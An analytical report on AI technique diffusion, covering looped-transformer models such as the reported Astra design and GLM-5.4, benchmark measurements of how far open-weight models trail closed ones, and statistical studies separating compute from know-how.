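On 1 September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that recurrent depth had improved the model's performance and that OpenAI's approach was similar to the one Geiping and colleagues had published. The article cited no document or benchmark. Its technical claims came from one unnamed person "with knowledge of Astra's development", as flyingpenguin's blog post *OpenAI Astra “Secret Technique” Actually a Decade Old* points out.

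Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If the leaked figure of 120 layers for GPT-4 is right, a token passes through at most about 240 layers in Astra, counting repeated passes. His statement doesn't show whether Astra uses looping, because a developer could also double the depth with ordinary layers.

In the Fortune article *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, Kahn (2026) paraphrases Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers as saying that the company limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, since safety researchers worry that looped models are harder to monitor. If the paraphrase is accurate, OpenAI has in effect confirmed that Astra uses the technique. Raschka, writing after Astra's release, found no official confirmation but thought it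 highly likely that the model uses looping. Astra probably does loop some of its layers.

It is less clear how much this improved Astra. Kahn writes that looped transformers have matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. That is hard to reconcile with *SMELT*'s results, and a looped model still has to compute every pass. The larger figures may come from comparisons of stored parameters. Raschka attributes most of Astra's progress to better training data and methods, which fits the modest gains in *SMELT*.

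### Loop-9B, Inkling 2 Mini and GLM-5.4

SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, announced a preview of its looped model on 30 October (TechNode, *SenseTime open-sources 9-billion-parameter AI model that reuses layers for deeper processing*, 2026). It released the full version, Loop-9B, with weights and code on 17 November. The model has 32 layers and runs 24 of them twice, so each token goes through 56 layer passes. SenseTime says it is competitive with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on selected tests of agents and data analysis (TechNode, *SenseTime releases open-weight Loop-9B model that reuses layers for deeper computation*, 2026).

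Thinking Machines Lab introduced Inkling 2 Mini on 20 November. The company said in its announcement that the model runs its middle layers three times for every token and reaches the right answer with fewer tokens (quoted in Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.4*).

Three days later Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, announced GLM-5.4, a flagship model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai's post describes looping as a way to get "a deeper network without increasing the parameter count". *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026) describes the post in detail. Z.ai converted the existing GLM-5 base model to the looped design through further training. The first 26 layers run once, the next 28 run twice and the last 24 run once, so each token passes through 106 layers instead of 78, or 36% more.

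The conversion caused problems that Z.ai had to solve:

- The numbers passed between layers grew with each pass, so the later layers received inputs unlike those they had been trained on. Z.ai added a gate that decides, for each token and pass, how much of the new result to keep.
- A separate KV cache for the second pass would have taken up too much memory. The second pass instead reuses entries from the first and keeps its own only for the latest 128 tokens.
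- The base model selects which earlier tokens to attend to. Z.ai found that the second pass could reuse this selection with almost no loss in performance.

Nanbeige's developers had found that sharing the KV cache between passes made their model worse, and that training from scratch worked better than converting a finished model. Z.ai chose conversion anyway, perhaps because it was much cheaper at 750 billion parameters, and added a small separate cache for recent text.

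Z.ai's only controlled comparison used a 30-billion-parameter model of the same design, with and without looping:

| Test | Ordinary (%) | Looped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 19.2 | 30.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 47.6 | 56.3 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts) | 40.3 | 47.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 50.2 | 53.5 |

The looped version used about 10% more training compute, but that alone would probably not raise an ordinary model's AIME score by 11 points, so looping likely helped. However, Z.ai ran the comparison itself, and the low starting scores make it hard to predict the effect on a much stronger model.

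Z.ai claimed that its flagship, GLM-5.4, performs comparably to models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters, but it didn't publish a benchmark table. Its documentation reports that GLM-5.4 beat its predecessor, GLM-5.3, in 51.1% of comparisons and lost in 23.1%, but doesn't describe the tasks or identify who judged them. As of 27 November, Z.ai had not released the weights, though it said it planned to do so after "necessary safety hardening". Until then, outsiders have a description of the method but can't measure how much looping improves performance.

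### Copying or work already under way

| Date | Model | Parameters | Layers that run more than once |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Huginn | 3.5 billion | 4 of 8, 32 times on average |
| October 2025 | Ouro | 2.6 billion | all 48, four times |
| July 2026 | Nanbeige4.2-3B | 3 billion | all 22, twice |
| July 2026 | Loopie | 20 billion | every layer, twice |
| *1 September 2026* | *Report about Astra* | | |
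| September 2026 (dated 10 August) | *SMELT* | up to 54 billion | middle half, twice |
| 17 November 2026 | Loop-9B | 9 billion | 24 of 32, twice |
| 20 November 2026 | Inkling 2 Mini | not stated | middle layers, three times |
| 23 November 2026 | GLM-5.4 | 750 billion | 28 of 78, twice |

The timing makes copying plausible. Three companies released looped models in one week, 77 to 83 days after the report. Z.ai also used a much larger model than any in the earlier public work. A company may hesitate to use a technique in its flagship model when it has been tested only in small ones, and news that OpenAI had used it in Astra would reduce that hesitation.

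Z.ai could have done the work in that time, because converting an existing model is much quicker than pretraining a new one. If the 30-billion-parameter test model also looped about a third of its layers, 10% more compute would be enough for looping during only a little over a quarter of its training.

The case that these companies developed looping in parallel is at least as strong as the case that they copied it. Chinese groups published several looped models before the report, so the engineers who would have had to copy the technique already knew it. SenseTime had a preview ready after 59 days, trained on text, images, code and tool use at lengths of up to 262,144 tokens. Z.ai says it tested looping at four sizes, from 1 billion to 750 billion parameters. The companies could have started all this work in September, but they would have had little time. FaceMind's founder says the company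 began working on looping in about 2022, but the claim appears in a promotional Sina article and has no independent support.

The details of the models fit either explanation. All three repeat their middle layers, as Huginn does, but their developers could have turned to Huginn after the report mentioned it or read about it when it came out in February 2025. Even a company that started because of the report must have taken most of its method from public papers or its own experiments.

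Most likely, research was already under way at some or all of these companies and the report made it a higher priority. The case for influence is strongest for Z.ai, which made the biggest commitment, but it hasn't said when its experiments began. A record dated before September would settle the question for Z.ai or SenseTime.

If Z.ai started working on looping because of the report, the reproduction lag was at most 83 days, not counting OpenAI's internal lead. That is shorter than the 130 days between o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1. If the companies were already working on looping, the figure doesn't measure a reproduction. Either way, the figure is weak evidence of how long OpenAI could have protected an original invention, because the idea had been public for eight years. OpenAI's secrets were its decision to use looping and whatever it had learned about making it work in a very large model.

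### Why closed developers gain more from public research

Every developer can use public research, but a closed developer can combine it with results that nobody else has. Suppose public research produces 12 useful ideas a year, while a closed developer finds another 4 and keeps each secret for six months. At any time, it knows all the public ideas and about two (4 × ½) that its rivals lack. If public research doubles to 24 ideas a year, everyone's models improve, but the closed developer still has about two extra ideas. Its advantage shrinks only if it finds fewer ideas of its own or rivals learn them sooner.

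A developer that publishes its improvements also helps the company it is trying to catch. OpenAI could read DeepSeek's paper on GRPO and the later corrections to it. It could also read *SMELT*'s comparison, which required dozens of training runs, without having to disclose whether its own experiments gave the same results.

More compute increases the advantage, because small experiments can mislead researchers about a public idea, as they did in DeepSeek's first attempts at reasoning. Raschka describes tests of Mixture-of-Recursions, a 2025 method in which a router chooses how many times each token passes through the same layers. The ordinary transformer did best at 135 million parameters, but the looped design matched and often beat it in larger models. A company with far more chips can test many published ideas at a realistic size and use the few that work.

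Closed labs gain only a limited advantage from combining public and private knowledge, because large open-weight developers also keep some results to themselves and can do the same. Public methods also benefit from outside checks. Outsiders found the error in DeepMind's scaling formula and the missing details in DeepSeek's account of R1, while a closed developer has to find the mistakes in its secret methods by itself. A lab that gets a published idea to work may also struggle to keep that secret, because rivals already have the paper and may need only a hint that the idea is worth another try.

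## Benchmark measurements of how far followers trail

Benchmark scores exist for nearly every major model, so researchers can measure the capability lag again with each release, even if they know nothing about the techniques behind it. Estimates from October 2025 to December 2026 range from about two to about ten months. Some of the range reflects real differences between models, but much of it comes from the choice of tests and the rule for deciding when one model has matched another.

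### Counting the days

The usual method is to take an open-weight model's score, find the first closed model that reached it, and count the days between. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released on 4 November 2026, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind.

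On 3 December K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and it was 93 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, and then it drops. If a new best open-weight model came out every 60 days and was always 64 days behind at release, the average lag would be 64 + 60/2 = 94 days. The lag at release is therefore shorter than the average over time, and published figures include both measures.

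The same lag in days can also represent different gaps in ability. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, a level that closed models had reached on 9 June. Closed models took 84 days to gain the next 14 points and match K3.1 Pro's score. They then gained another 31 points in at most 93 days, reaching 368 with Claude Fable 5.2. When closed models improve faster, a follower that stays the same number of points behind will have a shorter lag in days.

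The method measures only how long ago a closed model first reached the score that open-weight models have now matched. It does not show how long Fable 5.2's lead will last. Nobody had matched its score of 368 by 3 December, so the length of that gap was still unknown and could not be included in the average.

### Estimates from 2024 to 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI used it in October 2025 to estimate that open models had trailed the leading models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3). Its 2024 estimate was about a year. Individual gaps varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but in the summer of 2024 Epoch AI rated Llama 3.1 405B level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

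That last result depends on Epoch AI's rule that a model has caught up if the difference in scores is not statistically significant. Llama scored 128.05 and Claude 130.00. Without that allowance, Llama would have been at least 71 days behind, because GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had scored 128.42. Raschka's figure for Llama is also 71 days.

Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model trailed the best closed model by an average of four months from January to May 2026. For each day, it found the latest date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. It counted a closed model as not significantly better if the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of resamples of the benchmark data. The average lag rose to six months when Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have a strictly higher score. The average gap was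 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open-weight models were falling further behind. Four months is well inside the earlier interval, and one study averaged over scores while the other averaged over days. The index had also changed. The same model, OpenAI's o3, scored about 144 in the October data and 147 in the May data.

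Government institutes have run their own tests, many of them on cyber tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, reports that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On simulated networks, where a model has to sustain a long attack by itself, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

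The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind across five fields. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates that model level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, which agrees with AISI's results on short tasks.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) put the next model, GLM-5.3, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, makes the lag seem shorter. It found that GLM-5.3 was strong at building sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. Five months earlier, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model able to do this. The two lags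 are compatible because two models can both do a kind of task without being equally good at it.

| Published | Source | Open-weight model | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | best at each score since 2023 | general ability (ECI) | 3.5 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | five fields | about 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | best on each day in 2026 | general ability (ECI) | 4 months, or 6 under the strict rule |
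| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | general ability | about 6 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 | cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | not stated | reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3 | cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | general ability (Progress Index) | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

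### Public and private tests

Developers can see the questions in a public benchmark and train on similar ones, which is much harder to do with a private benchmark. A 2026 analysis covered about 110 cases, across 17 benchmarks, in which an open-weight model reached a closed model's earlier score. It found lags of roughly four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones.

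CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro show the same pattern in a single model. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about level with closed models released two months earlier, but it trailed by eight months on the set CAISI had fixed in advance, which included non-public tests.

CAISI combined its tests with a method from educational testing, which estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions together. The chance that model i solves task j is

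p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty and σ is the logistic function. CAISI then rescales ability so that 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds. If V4 Pro solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would be expected to solve it 93% of the time.

Some of CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 appear below. Z.ai had said the model's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

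| Test | Questions | GLM-5.2 (%) | Claude Opus 4.8 (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (mathematics) | public | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | public | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | public | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | private | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.8 in mathematics and science but scored 19 points lower on the private test. The secrecy of the private questions does not explain all of this difference, because the mathematics and science tests are nearly saturated and can hardly separate strong models. GLM-5.2 also trailed Opus 4.8 on the public software test.

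Epoch AI thinks it plausible that open-weight developers tune their models to public benchmarks more aggressively. Private tests, however, can make followers look further behind than they are. To protect their questions, evaluators often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and faulty hosting can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to one of the private tests, FrontierMath. But CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented chips under its own control and reproduced DeepSeek's reported GPQA score, so bad hosting probably doesn't explain the eight-month gap. Public tests probably make followers look closer than they are, though perhaps not by the full factor of two.

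### One model, several lags

The choice of index can affect the measured lag as much as the choice between public and private questions. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis from SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) scored Kimi K3 above Claude Fable 5 on a set of four agent benchmarks. That would put Kimi K3 less than two months behind when its weights came out in July. Raschka's figure for the same model is 95 days. Cloutier and colleagues still preferred Fable 5 for their own daily work.

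K3 was much further behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, so a single number of days can't describe its lag. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 got an average of 17 steps into a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the leading US models reached 28.5. K3 achieved the most serious kind of exploit in none of 41 attempts, while the leading models achieved it in an average of 20.

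Tests also differ in what they hold equal across models. AISI allowed every model 100 million tokens for each attempt on its simulated network. An attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a user could have made about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus and kept the best. A comparison at equal cost might well show a shorter lag.

Cloutier and colleagues objected to using one index for all years, because every benchmark is made for the models of its time. They split the history into three eras, each with its own tests, and measured how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model of each era. In the first era, Llama 2 70B scored 39.9 against GPT-3.5 Turbo's 75.7, and open-weight models caught up only with Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, almost 20 months after ChatGPT's launch. Yet human raters had found Llama 2-Chat roughly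 level with ChatGPT in conversation a year earlier. Catching up took 8.5 months in the reasoning era and, in the agent era, 4.8 months comparing Kimi K2.6 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 6 months comparing GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2.

They conclude that the time halves with each era, but this rule rests on only three eras, and the fall from 8.5 months to 6 is only about 29%. AISI also found a shrinking lag on cyber tasks, but the analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the gap was smallest around DeepSeek-R1's release in January 2025 and has grown since. There is good evidence that the lag is several months, but not on whether it is growing or shrinking.

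### Matching a score without the method

The reasoning models show how far a capability lag can be from a reproduction lag. All three lags below run from o1-preview's release in September 2024:

| Source | Open-weight model that caught up | Capability lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 130 days |
| Cloutier and colleagues | updated DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* | none | at least 11 months |

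The last result, from 2025, comes from a single private benchmark. But DeepSeek published its training method along with R1, so the reproduction lag, counted from the release of o1-preview, was at most 130 days regardless of the benchmark used. The extra months in the other rows reflect model quality, which also depends on the pretrained model, data and compute.

Differences in compute can hide the spread of a technique. Suppose performance depends on training compute times the compute multiplier of the developer's methods. A closed developer with 10 units of compute and a secret technique worth a factor of 3 has the equivalent of 30 units. A rival without the technique can match it by using 30 units, which ends the capability lag even though the technique hasn't spread. Another rival that learns the technique but has only 3 units gets the equivalent of 9, so it may still trail for a long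 time.

Epoch AI lists the training compute of Kimi K2.5 as 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that of GPT-5, as a speculative estimate, as 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 11 times as much. K2.5 scored 148.2 on the ECI, close to GPT-5's 150.0, less than six months after GPT-5 came out. Moonshot must have made up for most of the missing compute, whether with its own methods, newer public research or the outputs of stronger models. A benchmark score cannot show which of these a developer used. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible reason for K3's weakness at exploits.

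Mixture-of-experts models show the opposite case, in which a follower has the method but not the score. Mistral released a working version of the design nine months after GPT-4 came out, but it scored almost 16 points lower than GPT-4 on MMLU. A capability lag is better evidence about a closed developer's combined lead in compute, data and secret methods than about the spread of any one method, and it covers only released models. If followers with much less compute trail by four to ten months overall, the secrets they lack have probably not given closed developers a lead of several years in the abilities tested. One valuable technique could still have stayed secret for several years if followers reached the same scores in other ways.

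## Statistical studies that separate compute from know-how

With data on enough models, researchers can estimate how much of a closed developer's lead in benchmark scores is associated with compute and treat the rest as know-how. In the most thorough study so far, compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. Some developers in the study needed far less compute than others to reach the same score, but it provides little evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic because estimates of their compute are mostly guesses.

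### How a developer's advantage becomes a compute multiplier

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The MIT team took each model's score y on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and fitted

ln( y / (1 − y) ) = β₀ + β · log₁₀(C) + p + d + ε

The left side is the log-odds of the score, and C is training compute. Releases are divided into three periods, and all models from the same period share the period effect p. All models from the same developer share the developer effect d. Ten large developers have their own d, and the rest are grouped by size. The remainder, ε, is specific to each model.

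The estimate for β is 0.789, so ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. If a developer's models score higher than their compute predicts, one can ask how much extra compute would have had the same effect. That factor is the developer's compute multiplier M:

β · log₁₀(M · C) = β · log₁₀(C) + d, and therefore M = 10^(d/β)

Microsoft's d is 1.407, which gives a multiplier of about 60 compared with small developers. By the same formula, the last period's effect of 0.692 means that a developer in early 2023 would have needed 7.5 times as much compute as one in late 2024 to get the same score.

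### What the study found

To estimate how much each factor contributed to the differences in scores, the team added the factors to the regression in every possible order and averaged how much each one improved the fit. Compute explained 32% of the variation, developer effects about 14% and shared progress about 7%. The other 47% was specific to individual models. The paper's headline range for developer effects is 14–18%, but they reach 34% in narrower samples of major developers' models.

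The next table breaks down, in log-odds, the rise in the best score and the fall in the compute that a major developer needed to score at least 15%.

| | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 8 × 10²³ to 4 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10²³ to 2.5 × 10²¹ |
| Change due to compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
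| Change due to shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Change due to developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Change due to the individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |

Growth in compute was more than enough to explain the improvement at the frontier. Know-how mattered much more for small models, where it replaced 98% of the compute.

Models from the same developer also differed greatly in efficiency. After adjusting for developer and period, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. All of a company's teams can in principle use its secrets, so most of this spread must have other causes, such as specialised models, failed experiments and errors in the compute figures.

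### Does the dominance of compute make secrets unimportant?

The frontier result compares models released well over a year apart, whose compute differed by a factor of 5,000. Developers competing at any one time have much more similar amounts of compute. If two developers have equal compute, it explains none of the difference between them, and a secret equivalent to ten times more compute would put one at 69% when the other is at 50%. Compute can therefore explain nearly all progress over time even if the leading developer is ahead because of its secrets.

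The study's estimates for closed developers are too imprecise to show whether this happens. The ranges below follow from the published standard errors and treat β as exact, so they are rough:

| Developer | Compute multiplier | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 60 | 37 to 99 |
| Google | 6.2 | 2 to 19 |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 0.6 to 8 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 0.2 to 550 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 0.2 to 380 |
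| xAI | 13 | 0.2 to 950 |

On these figures, OpenAI might have used compute anywhere from a fifth as efficiently as a small developer to hundreds of times as efficiently. The range is wide partly because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have only large models in the data, which makes it hard to separate the effect of their methods from that of scale. β also depends on the sample. It is 1.10 for the major developers' smaller models but 0.47 for their larger ones. With the lower value, compute would account for about 1.7 of the 2.5 points between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, leaving considerably more for know-how.

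For 16 models, mostly large proprietary ones, the compute figures are based on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without these models and still found that compute dominated. The best model in that version is DeepSeek-V3, and its compute figure seems to be wrong. The study lists V3 at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is the result of applying the usual formula to all 671 billion parameters. But V3 uses only 37 billion of them per token, so the correct figure is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

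The error in effect counts the saving from a well-known technique as additional compute. V3's score is 1.8 points of log-odds above Llama 2 70B's. Compute accounts for about 1.5 of those points with the study's figure, but only about 0.5 with the corrected one. This calculation is rough, because correcting every such model would also change β.

Even a precise developer effect would not measure secret methods alone, because the team's definition of "secret sauce" includes good datasets, teacher models and engineering skill. Microsoft's high multiplier probably owes a lot to its Phi models, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) mentions as an example of what synthetic training data can achieve. According to the same essay, DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Distillation can therefore make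 a developer look more efficient in the regression.

The opposite error is also possible, because some know-how makes a large run feasible instead of making it more efficient. If a secret way of stabilising training lets a developer use ten times as many chips, the regression attributes the resulting improvement entirely to compute.

A fixed developer effect also cannot show a secret spreading. Suppose only one company has a technique worth a factor of four in the first half of the data, and everyone has it in the second half. The regression would give that company a constant multiplier of two, the geometric mean of four and one, and treat the rest as shared progress or noise. Mertens and colleagues had too few models to let developer effects change over time.

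Finally, the main analysis leaves out ten reasoning models, including o1, because the data did not capture the compute they use while answering. Including them made frontier progress appear less dependent on scale. Omitting them is a serious gap because reinforcement learning for reasoning was the most valuable known secret of the period. The study is good evidence that compute drove most progress in conventional models up to March 2025, but weak evidence about what a closed developer's secrets were worth.

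### GPT-3, a case where compute was the main obstacle

Case studies can look directly at what held followers back. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), by Ben Cottier, covers GPT-3 and eight similar models. OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later, but the first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3 itself, Meta's OPT-175B, came 23 months after the paper.

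Cottier concluded that the cost of compute was the largest obstacle and engineering expertise the second largest. In an average project of this kind, compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries (90% interval 3 to 81). Data and algorithmic ideas were not serious obstacles, since data was comparatively cheap and most of the ideas were public. By the time Meta succeeded, the task had become much easier:

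| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of the final run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| Compute cost including experiments | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Money and skill could partly replace each other. Cottier thought that with about $2 million for compute, only the top three to seven AI labs had the people and hardware to replicate GPT-3. With $10 million, he thought, about four people with two years of combined experience in training large models would have been enough, because the larger budget would have covered their mistakes. After OPT-175B, researchers who only wanted to study or use such a model needed neither the money nor the skill to train one, since they could ask Meta for the weights.

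DeepMind and Google already had the compute and the engineers. Cottier thinks they mainly lacked the insight that a model like GPT-3 would be so useful and that further scaling would bring predictable gains. He estimates that if OpenAI had kept quiet, another developer would have discovered GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind them within about six months (90% interval 1 to 18 months). This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but few others have tried to estimate how much time secrecy would have gained. The estimate covers discovery, and a developer with less money would still have had to pay to build the model.

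### How fast methods improve

The value of a secret also depends on how quickly everyone else's methods improve. Researchers usually express this as the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given performance. The best-known estimate, by Ho and colleagues (2024), is based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses it alongside newer estimates. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with risks from AI, instead tracks the most efficient model yet to reach each level of capability.

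Two other studies used small models under controlled conditions. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) used records from a public contest in which entrants train a GPT-2-sized model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Patel and Han, 2026) combined public training recipes and datasets from different years.

| Source | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed |
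|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues | shared progress, 2022–2025 | about 3.5-fold |
| Gundlach | small models, fixed data | 1.6-fold |
| Patel and Han | small models, recipes and data, 2019–2025 | 1.6-fold |
| Epoch AI | all training, a best guess | 10-fold (80% interval 2 to 50) |
| MIRI | catching up, including post-training, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

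These sources measure different things. The catch-up figure is highest partly because it is based on the most efficient model at each level, which may be distilled or specialised. That makes it relevant to followers, but it doesn't show how fast they learn the leader's methods. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found much less change in the best scores for a given amount of pretraining compute. On most of its six benchmarks, the limits estimated from older models also fitted newer ones well, with mathematics the clear exception.

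Statistical estimates of this kind also have a selection problem. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers choose how much compute to use after seeing how good their methods are. If developers with better methods use more data, a regression misattributes some of the progress to data and understates progress in methods. If they use less, it overstates that progress. In one simulation with true progress of 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% when better methods went with more data and 93% when they went with less. Whitfill's first-pass comparison with controlled experiments suggests that Ho and colleagues overstated progress about ninefold, although the two kinds of study differ in many other ways.

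Much of the improvement may come from data. Patel and Han found that, at 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better public datasets cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, while better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Followers can download those datasets, but a closed developer's private data doesn't spread the same way. The effect of better data could also be smaller in large models, which have more capacity for text of mixed quality. The two gains did not fully multiply. Their product is about 44, but the joint yearly rate of 1.57 compounds to only about 15 over six years.

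### Gains that grow with compute

The low rates for small models and the higher ones for large models would make sense if the most important techniques help more at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested this by comparing transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. If the reducible part of the loss falls as C^(−a) for LSTMs and faster, as C^(−b), for transformers, then the transformer's compute multiplier grows as

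C^(b/a − 1)

With b/a = 1.2, for example, a hundred times more compute would make the multiplier 2.5 times larger. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage rose from 7.9-fold at an easy loss target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolating to 2023 compute levels gives 352-fold. Multiplying this by 3.7 for the 2022 correction of the scaling laws and by 2.6 for all the smaller changes together gives a total of about 3,360. The transformer and the scaling-law correction account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

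Most of the smaller changes, such as better optimisers and ways of encoding position, gave gains of less than a factor of two each, and these gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains of all the tested changes, including the transformer, gives a factor of 21.7 at small scale, but the changes together gave only 7.9. A rival who obtained a long list of a competitor's small improvements would likewise gain less than the product of their separate gains.

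The weak point is the extrapolation, because the largest model had 29 million parameters and the team projected the results across about five orders of magnitude of compute. An earlier version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* put the total at 6,930, twice the later figure. But Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites supporting evidence from two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models also grows with compute, to 7-fold in one and 20-fold in the other, whereas Gundlach's team had assumed a constant factor of two.

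The two largest gains came from published work, so this history provides little evidence about a large secret one. It also leaves out RLHF and reinforcement learning for reasoning. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), by Steven Byrnes, argues that such changes matter but can't sensibly be expressed as savings in compute.

A scale-dependent technique is worth less to a follower with little compute than to the leader. If b/a is 1.2, a technique that multiplies the leader's compute by ten multiplies a follower's by only four when the follower has a hundredth of the leader's compute.

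Such a developer would also have trouble finding the technique independently. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help most at scale need the most compute to discover and validate. DeepSeek's early reasoning experiments are an example. Rivals with plenty of compute would have less trouble. Forethought argues that large gains are hard to miss at large scale, since even a badly built transformer would now easily beat an LSTM. If so, such a secret is hardest to keep from the leader's closest competitors and stays hidden longest from the developers who would benefit least from it.

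Distillation can partly make up for a developer's shortage of compute. Epoch AI guesses that it can cut the compute needed for a broad range of abilities severalfold, but probably not enough to close a tenfold gap.

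## Company statements, court records and leaks on how know-how travels

Court records, company statements and press leaks describe some of the ways a method gets from one developer to another, which benchmark scores and regressions can't show. But they cover only transfers that somebody noticed and had a reason to make public.

*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) divides what rivals might want into finished models, algorithmic secrets, training data and hardware. Helen Toner heads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. Researchers who change jobs mostly take algorithmic secrets with them, distillation yields training data, and a thief may get any of the four.

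### Staff who change employer

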